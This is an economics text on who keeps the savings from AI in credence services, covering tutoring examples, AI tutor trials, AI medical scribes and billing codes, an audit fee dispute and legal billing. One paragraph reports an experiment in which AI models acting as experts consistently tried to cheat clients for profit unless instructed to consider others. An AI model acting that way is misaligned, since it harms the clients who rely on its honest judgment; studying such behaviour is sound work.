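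*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) turns this model into a game for people and AI models. Each client has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert learns which. A client receives 10 points if an expert solves the problem and 1.6 points for staying out of the market. The expert can use a treatment that costs them 6 points and solves both kinds of problem, or one that costs 2 points and solves only the small one.

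Experts who care only about money always choose the cheap treatment, and clients expect this. Competition pushes the price down to 3 points. At that price, a client gains 7 with a small problem and loses 3 with a big one, for an average gain of 2, which is slightly more than the client would get by staying away. The expert earns 1, so together they gain 3. If every client received the right treatment, which costs 4 on average, the two would together gain 6, twice as much.

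Two rules could in theory recover the loss. If clients can see which treatment they received, an expert who charges 7 for the costly one and 3 for the cheap one earns 1 point either way and has no reason to pick the wrong one. If the expert must solve the problem, an expert who charges a flat price of 5 also earns 1 point on average and gives the costly treatment only to clients who need it. Under either rule, clients gain 5 points on average.

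When people played both roles in Erlei's experiments, liability made the market more efficient, but letting clients verify the treatment did not. Human experts were more honest than the theoretical model assumes. AI experts consistently tried to cheat unless their instructions gave them some concern for others. When they served human clients, they earned more than human experts, at the clients' expense. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and each game lasted a single round, so no expert had a reputation to protect.

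### Labour as a sign of quality

A parent cannot easily tell how well a teacher teaches but can count the pupils in the class. Clients look at the hours on a lawyer's bill, and patients notice how many minutes the doctor spent with them. People who take more time usually do a better job, and time costs money, so a careless seller cannot cheaply imitate a careful one.

Suppose one tutor spends an hour preparing each lesson and another spends none. A parent who sees a worksheet built around the child's own mistakes can infer that somebody worked on it. Once a program can produce a similar worksheet in a minute, both tutors can hand one over, and the parent can no longer tell from it which tutor prepared. Billed hours also become harder to interpret, since a lawyer who bills five hours instead of ten may have skipped half the work or done all of it with a better tool.

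Hours were never a perfect sign of quality, since a slow lawyer also bills more of them. But buyers have no ready substitute for judging quality, and some still want human labour. Legal Futures' *AI leading to "radical shift" in client expectations* describes interviews with 16 law firm leaders, who complained that clients want both lower costs through AI and more human oversight. Sellers also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Billing Transparency Tells a Story That's Good for Law Firms* (2026), the author recalls proposing that firms report their AI use in their bills and being told that clients would then ask for savings.

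People may also treat unaided effort as evidence of ability even when they have better evidence. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked 20 other workers by how many correct answers they expected each to give in a second job, and earned money for good predictions. Each profile showed the person's accuracy in the first job and how much they had relied on AI. Accuracy mattered most, but someone whose accuracy was 10 percentage points lower could still rank higher by relying less on AI.

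### Four outcomes of one saving

A hypothetical company charges $60 for a private lesson. The lesson takes two hours of a tutor's time at $30 an hour, one with the pupil and one for preparation and marking, so the company just covers its cost. The family would pay up to $80 if it knew exactly how much the pupil learns. A program, whose price we can ignore, then takes over the preparation and marking.

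| What happens | Price | Cost | Value to the family | Family's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | $60 | $60 | $80 | $20 | $0 |
| The price falls | $30 | $30 | $80 | $50 | $0 |
| The company keeps the saving | $60 | $30 | $80 | $20 | $30 |
| Quality falls unseen | $60 | $30 | $50 | −$10 | $30 |
| The tutor spends the saved hour with the pupil | $60 | $60 | $100 | $40 | $0 |

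The price falls if rivals have the same program and families trust that the lessons are equally good. That trust is harder to establish than in the earlier example of tax returns, where customers saw no difference between preparers. A family that sees one lesson for $30 among others for $60 may take the low price as a sign that the lesson is worse. The company can keep the saving more easily when it charges a fixed fee and the program replaces work the family never saw, such as marking.

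Quality is most likely to fall unnoticed when buyers seldom return, nobody checks results and the seller earns more by finishing sooner. In the example, the program's worksheets are generic and the tutor no longer learns from marking what the pupil misunderstood. The company gains $30 and the family loses $30, so society is no better off for the invention.

The saved time is most likely to go back into the service when staff care about the result and don't profit from shorter hours, or when a school has a fixed budget and a fixed number of teachers. The extra time can help a great deal there. *What's Old Is New* (2026) finds that small-group tutorials in a university probability course improved learning compared with ordinary weekly sections of the same length, although students could skip the ordinary sections. Most of the Danish chatbot users described earlier spent the time they saved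 on other tasks, but their answers do not show whether clients or pupils benefited. Law firms also say that clients get the gain as better work, as does the Bloomberg Law opinion piece *AI’s Promise for Clients Isn’t Lower Bills, It’s Better Outcomes*, but a firm that kept the saving would have every reason to say the same.

In three of the four outcomes the price stays at $60. The company's accounts would not be enough to tell the outcomes apart either. If the company keeps the saving, its price, cost and profit are the same whether the lessons stay as good or get worse. If the tutor spends the saved hour with the pupil, the accounts look as they did before the program arrived. Even a lower price is weak evidence that the family has gained. If the price falls to $30 and the value of the lesson falls to $50, the family's gain is still $20. Telling these cases apart requires some measure of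 what pupils have learned.

### Why sellers might cut what nobody measures

A theory by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) predicts unseen cuts in quality when workers divide their effort among several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. A school can count how many pupils pass a test but cannot easily measure whether they become curious. In the simplest version of the model, teachers care how much they work but not which task they work on. Even a small bonus for passes then moves all their effort to the test, because they lose money for each hour they spend on curiosity. Since the school cannot pay a bonus for curiosity, teachers will work on both only if there is no bonus for passes either. The best contract may therefore be a flat salary, which works because people will do a fair amount without a bonus.

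A tutoring company can easily count lessons per day. If it pays tutors per lesson, they can use a program that saves an hour of preparation to fit in more lessons. If it pays a flat salary, they have less reason to rush but also less reason to learn the program.

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) asked instead who has the right to decide. Suppose a school wants tutoring but cannot specify in a contract everything that makes it good. A private contractor can make any saving the contract does not forbid and keep the money. If a change saves $20 a lesson but loses pupils $30 worth of learning, the contractor makes it, although the loss exceeds the saving by $10. A manager employed by the school would need its permission and would keep little of the saving, so the harmful cut is less likely. But that manager also has little reason to look for harmless savings, so the theory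 favours public provision where cost cuts seriously harm quality that a contract cannot describe, rather than in every case. The paper's example was prisons, which a private operator can run more cheaply by hiring less qualified guards.

A trial in Turkey found something close to a decline in quality that buyers cannot see. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers in a chain of schools an AI assistant, which most used to write lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. The chain is private, and the trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). Average exam results did not change, so parents who looked at them would have seen nothing wrong. But pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the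 group to about the 46th percentile, and they found the classes less enjoyable, interesting and important. Among pupils of weaker teachers, exam results and confidence fell too.

Sungu and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has different interests. The result fits that description but does not test either theory, because the researchers did not vary pay or ownership. They also did not observe lessons or examine the AI material, and teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools.

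### What keeps quality up

Reputation restrains sellers who want clients to come back, but only to the extent that clients can recognise bad work. Ratings can still help. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for clients of expert services, while giving clients the chance to diagnose their own problem did not. But patients can probably rate a doctor's manner more accurately than the diagnosis, so a polite program could get good ratings even if its diagnoses were poor.

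Liability works well in the laboratory, where everyone can see whether the expert solved the problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) points out that clients in real markets often cannot prove fraud or negligence. A client who loses a lawsuit, for example, may have had a bad lawyer or a bad case. Many professions still require a licensed person to take responsibility for work that AI helped to produce, which gives that person a reason to check it.

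Professional norms may explain why human experts cheat less than the theory predicts. Erlei warns that delegating decisions to AI can displace some of the experts' concern for clients. But sellers can also instruct the AI to consider clients' interests. In the experiments, many human experts who could choose their AI's objective chose to maximize total gain rather than their own profit. When clients could see that choice, these experts drew clients away from selfish experts, and the market became very efficient even without liability. The improvement disappeared when clients could not see the choice.

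Payment by results removes the need to count hours. Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* suggests that AI may lead to wider use of success fees, where a lawyer earns more by winning. Success fees suit a claim for damages better than the drafting of a contract, whose flaws may not surface for ten years. Payment by results can also make sellers avoid difficult clients, and Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies again, because a tutor whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test.

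Outside inspectors can check quality that individual buyers cannot. McGurk and Khachaturov draw on Darby and Karni to argue that formal verification emerges when there is a large gap between claimed and checkable quality, the market is large enough to cover the fixed cost, and buyers can act together. A university with 40,000 students meets these conditions by itself. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's provost asked researchers to test the university's AI assistant before it was offered to everyone.

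### Three trials of AI tutors

The Maryland experiment is one of three randomised trials, all reported in 2026, of products sold or described as AI tutors. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers the Maryland trial.

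| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Use | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | The typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
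| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 on grades in sections of the same course; −0.29 in all courses |

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, put pupils in pairs at a tablet or computer, and led a class discussion afterwards. The estimated gain would take a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, but the range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm ran the tests without knowing which pupils had used it. Stronger pupils gained more. A pupil one standard deviation above the average gained an estimated 0.45 standard deviations, and one equally far below gained about 0.06. The program improved lessons in a country short of qualified teachers but saved no teaching time, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a school that used it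 to employ fewer teachers.

Pupils mostly did the exercises without using Khanmigo. They typically asked it for help in only 17 per cent of the sessions where they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low found gains about as large as those from Khan Academy exercises without AI, which suggests that the additional practice explains them. According to the education news site Chalkbeat, the researchers wrote that human attention may be "the key ingredient".

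The program was nevertheless cheap, at about $15 per pupil a year. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. If tutoring costs $3,000, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations costs $1,000 with a human tutor and about $21 with the program. This comparison understates the program's cost, because it ran in sessions that a teacher or specialist already led. Buying four licences for one pupil would also not produce four times the gain.

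A tutor that lowers grades would be the worst outcome for a buyer, but the Maryland trial is better evidence that students ignored this product than that AI tutoring harms them. Grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, and Liu and colleagues also found that students took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that hardly anyone used the assistant. If the fall in grades came only from the 15 per cent who did, they would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to drop a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent. That is hard to believe, since about 40 per cent of users had only one session. Chance differences between the 15 instructors with the tool and the 15 without are a more plausible cause, particularly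 if instructors graded their own students. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer; most left it to answer directly.

*StudentBench* (2026), another trial, reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes, whose instructors designed their own AI tools. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results when pupils had to master each exercise with the AI's help.

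The benefit of AI also depends on the user. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University studied a technical subject for three days, some with ChatGPT and some with other resources. Those with ChatGPT did better on average, but people skilled at questioning and checking it gained most, and the least skilled gained little or did worse. Students' grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would gain.

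A school that buys an "AI tutor" knows very little about what its pupils will get, and good homework may not show that they are learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. A parent who checks the homework could think a product that does the pupil's work is as good as one that teaches.

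### What buyers pay when they know about the AI

If buyers cannot judge quality, telling them that a seller used AI could replace the sign of quality they lost, or it could frighten them. The clearest evidence on payment comes from a product that buyers could judge. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design small computer games with an AI coding agent and had an AI design others alone. After trying each game, buyers named the price they would really pay to play it for another minute.

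In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human ones when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. This 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. Buyers had paid attention, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 93 per cent of games. Professional designers expected to beat the AI by 17 cents but did no better than it.

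In art auctions, by contrast, people bid less for artwork they believed involved AI, and even slight involvement lowered bids a lot, according to research by Mandel and Imas that McGurk and Khachaturov cite. Those bidders could see the picture, so they may have wanted the human work itself, as concert audiences do. That preference seems to matter less in a one-minute game.

In an experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI for a task. Familiarity may weaken such reactions. Schilke and Reimann had found that people place less trust in those who disclose AI use, and expected this to persist. But *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports no penalty for disclosing AI use among software professionals reviewing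 code, 97.8 per cent of whom used AI to write code. However, these reviewers could read the code, and the label still named a human author who was responsible for it.

Clients of a doctor or tutor have neither advantage, so a label may affect them more. If families learn that the company selling the $60 lesson uses AI, and believe that four in five such companies let quality slip, they will pay at most 0.2 × $80 + 0.8 × $50 = $56, and the price has to fall by $4. A company that kept its lessons as good as before loses the same $4 as one that did not, so both would rather not disclose that they use AI. A label that only discloses the use of AI therefore passes a little of the saving to families but does not reward quality. Erlei's clients responded so well because they learned whether the program served their interests or only the seller's, which is more useful to know.

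## Who has kept the savings from AI in medicine, audit and law

In American medicine, the first AI programs to save doctors a noticeable amount of work have probably raised the bills that insurers and patients pay. In audit, a large client argued that AI justified a lower fee and got one. Most buyers of either service struggle to judge its quality, so much of the difference must come from other factors, such as who pays, whether the payer can go elsewhere and how the two sides set the price.

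### How a fuller note raises the bill

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor checks and signs. It replaces typing, much of which doctors used to do in the evening. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), published by the US government's audit office, GAO, cites a survey in which 28 per cent of clinicians used AI for notes or billing codes in 2026, up from 21 per cent in 2024.

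The note also determines the payment. American insurers pay for most office visits by code, from level 1 to level 5, based on either how difficult the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Suppose a patient has high blood pressure and diabetes, both under control. The doctor renews the blood pressure prescription and asks a few questions about the diabetes but, in a hurry, mentions only the blood pressure in the note. One stable long-term illness makes this a level 3 visit. A scribe would list both illnesses, and two stable illnesses plus a prescription qualify for level 4. If the insurer pays $90 for level 3 and $125 for level 4, the clinic earns $35 more for the same visit.

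Hospital stays work in a similar way. A hospital usually receives one payment for the whole admission, and a secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, can move the admission into a higher-paying tier. A program that reads laboratory results can suggest a diagnosis of anaemia after a single low blood count that a human coder might have missed.

Coding intensity is the severity or complexity of the billing codes a medical provider records for its visits and admissions. It can rise because patients are sicker, because notes are more complete, or because providers bill for more than the rules allow, which insurers call upcoding. Sicker patients usually need more care, but more complete notes and upcoding raise the bill without any change in care.

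Pass-through rules assume that a seller changes its price when its costs change. Here the price of each code stays the same, but the clinic bills for a more expensive code. An index that follows the price of a level 4 visit would show no inflation, so statisticians would count the extra $35 as more medical care. Even when the codes are correct, insurers can pay more than they planned. If they agreed to the level 4 rate when doctors routinely under-recorded their visits, they will pay it for many easier visits once the notes are complete.

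### Time for doctors, revenue for hospitals

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco health system from January 2023 to the start of April 2025. The system offered its doctors an AI scribe without asking them to see more patients in return, and 698 adopted one while 867 did not. The researchers compared the change in adopters' billing after they started with the change in the other doctors' billing over the same weeks, which removes the effects of lasting differences between doctors and of trends that affected everyone.

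Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) and had 0.80 more visits a week than they otherwise would have. RVUs are the points that Medicare gives each service for the work and expense it involves. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per doctor, with a 95 per cent interval of about $1,400 to $4,600. Insurers did not reject a larger share of adopters' claims.

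Most of the gain seems to have come from extra visits rather than higher billing codes. The average visit brought in 0.04 more RVUs, or about $1.30. Doctors in the study averaged roughly seven to ten visits a week, since many at a teaching hospital see patients only part of the time. Higher codes would account for 0.3 to 0.4 of the weekly gain of 1.81 RVUs, unless adopters were much busier than average. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher codes reflected more care, more accurate notes or upcoding. Their adopters were volunteers at a single health system.

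A study of more than 8,500 doctors at five American hospitals found similarly modest effects. According to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that helped to lead it, scribes cut the time spent on notes by 16 minutes a day, or 10 per cent, and doctors fitted in half a visit more each week. That is a saving of 80 minutes in a five-day week, of which the extra half-visit might take 15, so the doctors kept most of the time. Another estimate is smaller. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that one large medical group saved 15,000 hours over 2.5 million uses, or about 22 seconds a use.

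Even a small saving may matter a great deal to doctors in ways that pay records would not show. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 52 to 39 per cent after 30 days with an AI scribe. The clinicians did less paperwork after hours and could give patients more attention.

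Companies that sell AI scribes advertise much more revenue than independent researchers have found. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, quotes one seller's claim of $13,000 a year per clinician, or about $1,080 a month. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology leaders, cites a case study of another product that found $1,004 a month. The five-hospital study found at least $167 a month, according to mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*.

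| Estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| First seller's claim | $13,000 |
| Case study of the second product | about $12,000 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | $3,044 |
| Five-hospital study | at least $2,000 |

Sellers choose which customers to write about, so the lower figures are a better guide to the typical clinic.

Competition has pushed suppliers of AI scribes to market them as a way to increase revenue. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that Doximity, a professional network for doctors, offers its scribe for free. Companies that charge therefore have to offer something more, and many now offer help in supporting higher billing codes. One maker of coding software for hospitals advertises $5 back for every dollar spent, which would leave the hospital with four fifths of the extra payments.

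### The insurers' evidence and the hospitals' reply

In a brief for the 34 Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, which together cover one in three Americans, Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent in the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent in the other hospitals.

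The clearest example is anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. The researchers compared hospitals where use of this code had grown by more than 30 per cent with other hospitals, and used blood transfusions as a sign of how much treatment patients received.

| Share of maternity admissions | Fast-growing hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Anaemia code, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
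| Transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at half the rate of the others, so some of the rise could come from recording anaemia that they used to leave out. But they went well past the others, which catching up would not explain. One insurer audited a hospital system where the code had jumped from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024, and found that fewer than 20 per cent of the cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer used its own obstetrician and picked one of the most extreme systems in the country, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

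HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), from an association of health-care finance managers, quotes its own analyst, Shawn Stack, who objects that the lack of a transfusion does not prove a diagnosis of anaemia after childbirth wrong, because doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or observation. This is a fair criticism of the transfusion test, but it does not apply to the audit, which compared the codes with the patients' charts.

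The larger weakness is the link to AI. Wennberg and colleagues infer it from the timing, the sudden jumps at particular hospitals and a list of press releases about the tools, without comparing hospitals that used AI coding with hospitals that did not. Hospitals were raising their codes long before AI coding. The brief itself cites research that found the same trend under human coders between 2012 and 2019, and Trilliant Health cites an estimate that upcoding brought hospitals an additional $14.6 billion in 2019.

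The dollar figures in the headlines are less well supported. According to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher …*, roughly $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied" to aggressive AI-enabled coding. The press release gives no method for either figure, and the brief describes one only for inpatient care.

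That method probably overstates how much coding added to spending. It compares what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. If insurers pay $15,000 for a simple admission and $20,000 for a complex one, an increase from 50 to 55 complex admissions out of 100 raises spending by $25,000. The method attributes the whole increase to coding, even if three of the five additional complex admissions were for patients who really were sicker.

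In September the insurers produced a new estimate that put the added cost at $942 million through 2025, Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*. About 70 per cent of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add …* (2026). The estimate covers the association's own insurers from 2023 to 2025, so it overlaps with the earlier figures, and adding them would count some costs twice.

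The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, rejects the charge. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives other reasons for the higher codes: patients are older and have more chronic illness, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with harder ones, official coding rules have changed, and AI makes codes more accurate while people still check them. It cites a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, which rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But that measure is calculated from billing codes, so more intensive coding would also raise it.

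Ageing and the move to outpatient care could well explain the slow rise at most hospitals. Neither explains what happened in some maternity wards, whose patients are young and still come to hospital to give birth. The American Hospital Association also has reason to question the insurers' consistency. Private insurers that run Medicare plans receive more money for members with more diagnoses, and some have argued that their own members are getting sicker. Medicare's advisers reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

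Trilliant Health, a market research company, advises both hospitals and insurers, so it is harder to tell which side its interests favor. At six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes, it found that the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose between 2018 and 2024 by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. The company concludes that doctors had probably been billing visits at too low a level, because of incomplete notes or fear of prosecution, and that the scribes corrected this.

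Trilliant's data cannot support that conclusion or the insurers', because they include no comparison group. Visits moved to higher codes across the country. By the company's earlier count, the share of existing patients' visits to doctors' offices that were billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 to 45.0 per cent between 2018 and 2023. The rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, and most of the period came before scribes were common. Trilliant's researchers also argue that fraud is unlikely because it would require unrelated hospitals to conspire, but insurers can overpay without fraud if each hospital separately buys a program that its maker has tuned to find the highest code the rules allow.

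Distinguishing better notes from upcoding would require comparing recordings of visits with the bills, and GAO warns that some scribes may not keep the recordings. Researchers at the University of Minnesota are using nationwide Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. McDill (2026), *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*, gives December 2026 as the completion date. Measuring how far scribes raised the codes would greatly improve on the present evidence, but claims can't show whether the new codes are right.

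### Insurers push the codes back down

Insurers have already begun to challenge higher billing codes. In October 2025 Cigna, one of the largest, began to lower many level 4 and 5 claims by one level automatically unless the notes clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. Other insurers compare each doctor's codes with those of colleagues who treat similar patients. Hospitals complain that insurers often lower claims without reading the notes, and that doctors must then appeal to get their money. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after protests, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict them. The San Francisco data, which showed no rise in claim denials, end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began.

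An insurer can also change who gains by cutting its rates for everyone. Suppose a clinic has 100 visits, half at $90 and half at $125, and earns $10,750. A scribe moves ten of the $90 visits up to $125, adding $350. The insurer then cuts all its fees by the same percentage to return its total spending to its original level.

| Share of clinics with a scribe | Income of a clinic with one | Income of a clinic without one |
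|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10,750 |
| Half | $10,922 | $10,578 |
| All | $10,750 | – |

When every clinic has an AI scribe, none earns more than before, and each has to pay for a subscription. But a clinic that gave up its scribe would lose money. Freelancers face the same bind in adopting AI, except that doctors keep the time they save. Until every clinic has a scribe, those without one lose money, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that providers slow to adopt such tools tend to be small, rural and independent.

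Hospitals and insurers also use up savings in a similar contest over prior authorization, the approval that insurers require before many treatments. Each round of a request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Hospitals now use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. If AI halves the cost of a round but doubles the number of rounds, the total cost stays the same. Several people at the Peterson workshop had seen requests multiply in this way and called it "bot wars". There is no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost of a claim once the cost of the AI is included.

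### What reaches patients and premiums

Some patients pay more immediately when a visit is billed at a higher code. A patient who owes 20 per cent of each bill pays $25 for the level 4 visit in the example instead of $18. A patient who has not yet used up the yearly deductible, the amount a patient must pay before the insurance starts, pays the whole additional $35. A patient with a flat $20 charge per visit pays the same amount for either code.

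Everyone else pays later, through premiums. The accounting firm PwC forecasts medical cost trend, which DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) defines as the yearly change in the cost of treating the same patient. For 2027 PwC expects 9 per cent in employers' plans and 8.5 per cent in plans that people buy for themselves. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70 per cent of the insurers PwC surveyed put providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising costs. For now, "plans are absorbing the cost", according to a PwC passage quoted in Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

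Insurers have a motive to blame hospitals for higher premiums, and the sums are small so far. If the $942 million covers everyone the Blue Cross companies insure, it comes to about $8 a person over three years. Their March brief attributes 1.8 percentage points of the 9 per cent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity, and inpatient care is only part of what a premium pays for. *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) points out that PwC ranks AI first among the new pressures on costs, but that older ones such as labour and supplies still account for more of the increase.

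In the long run, American law also gives insurers less reason to resist higher codes, because it requires them to spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. If that share is 85 per cent, an insurer that pays $85 in claims can charge $100 and keep $15 for its own costs and profit. If claims rise by a tenth, it can charge $110 and keep $16.50. An insurer that didn't expect the higher codes loses money in the first year, because it has already set its premiums, but it can recover afterwards. Large employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly have to absorb the cost or pass it on to those workers.

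Evidence that cheaper administration lowers bills is hard to find. GAO cites a software company's claim that its program cut annual medical coding costs in one health system's emergency departments by more than $1 million. Insurers pay that system according to the codes, not the cost of writing them, so the system keeps the savings. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) cites an earlier forecast that AI could lower American health spending by 5 to 10 per cent within five years, and quotes the physician Suhas Gondi, who says that without a competitive market such efficiencies "just lead to more profit".

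The companies that make billing tools blame the payment rules, not AI, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. These companies have a financial interest in the question, but a payment that grows with the list of diagnoses would reward longer lists whoever wrote them.

### KPMG and its auditor

Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the body that coordinates KPMG's national firms. The Irish Times, citing unnamed people who knew of the talks, reports that KPMG told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it did not cut the fee substantially. The published accounts show that the fee fell from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14 per cent in dollars. KPMG would have paid in sterling, so the true cut may differ a little.

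Grant Thornton would not discuss the negotiations. It said in general terms that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment", so its fees cover both its people and the technology that supports them. This is Baumol's argument applied to an audit. The program can check invoices ever more cheaply, but a partner still has to decide whether the client's explanation is plausible, and that partner's pay rises with everyone else's. A firm trying to protect its fee would also make this argument. Grant Thornton's head of digital audit had written publicly that the work was becoming "faster" and "smarter".

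KPMG said that developing and running AI can add costs, and that the most likely effect of AI in audit is better quality. That position is awkward for KPMG, because its own audit clients can now use the argument it made to Grant Thornton.

The fee alone does not show how much of the saving KPMG received. In the earlier invented example, where a program cut the cost of an $8,000 audit by $2,500, a 14 per cent fee reduction would give the client about 45 per cent of the saving. If Grant Thornton's costs fell by less than the $59,000 it gave up, KPMG received more than the whole saving. AI was also only one of KPMG's arguments for a lower fee. KPMG argued too, as a client could have in 1990, that its accounts were fairly simple and that an auditor of several years' standing should know them well.

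Few clients are as well placed as KPMG to negotiate a discount. It knows what an audit involves and roughly how long each part takes, so an audit is hardly a credence service for it. A European survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in every country but one, while audit firms were spending heavily on AI. These increases suggest that KPMG's discount was an exception, but they do not prove that audit firms are keeping the savings, because auditors' wages have probably risen too.

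A cheaper audit can also harm lenders and others outside the company, who rely on the result but take no part in negotiating the fee. If Grant Thornton recovered the $59,000 by checking fewer transactions, KPMG would save money and the readers of its accounts would bear the risk. A discount is less worrying when the client could have spotted a worse audit, as KPMG could.

### Why lawyers' hourly rates are a poor guide

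Many law firms bill by the hour, but hourly rates alone don't show whether clients have kept the savings from AI, because the average rate can rise steeply while clients pay less. For example, a contract might once have needed eight hours from a junior lawyer at $300 an hour and two from a partner at $900. If a program now does most of the drafting, the junior might spend two hours on it and the partner three, because someone has to check the program's work. With each lawyer's rate unchanged, the average hourly rate rises from $420 to $660, while the client's bill for the lawyers' time falls from $4,200 to $3,300.

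| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's hours | 8 | 2 |
| Partner's hours | 2 | 3 |
| Bill | $4,200 | $3,300 |
| Average rate per hour | $420 | $660 |

The client saves 21 per cent, although the average hourly rate has risen by 57 per cent and neither lawyer charges more than before. The firm could instead raise both lawyers' rates by 27 per cent and collect the old $4,200 for five hours' work. To find out who has gained, a client has to compare total bills for similar work, which is difficult when no two lawsuits are alike.

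The example fits what law firm leaders told Legal Futures about clients wanting both lower costs and closer human oversight. Oversight takes the firm's most expensive hours, so it offsets part of the savings. The remaining bill is mostly for partners' time, so it will then rise with partners' earnings.

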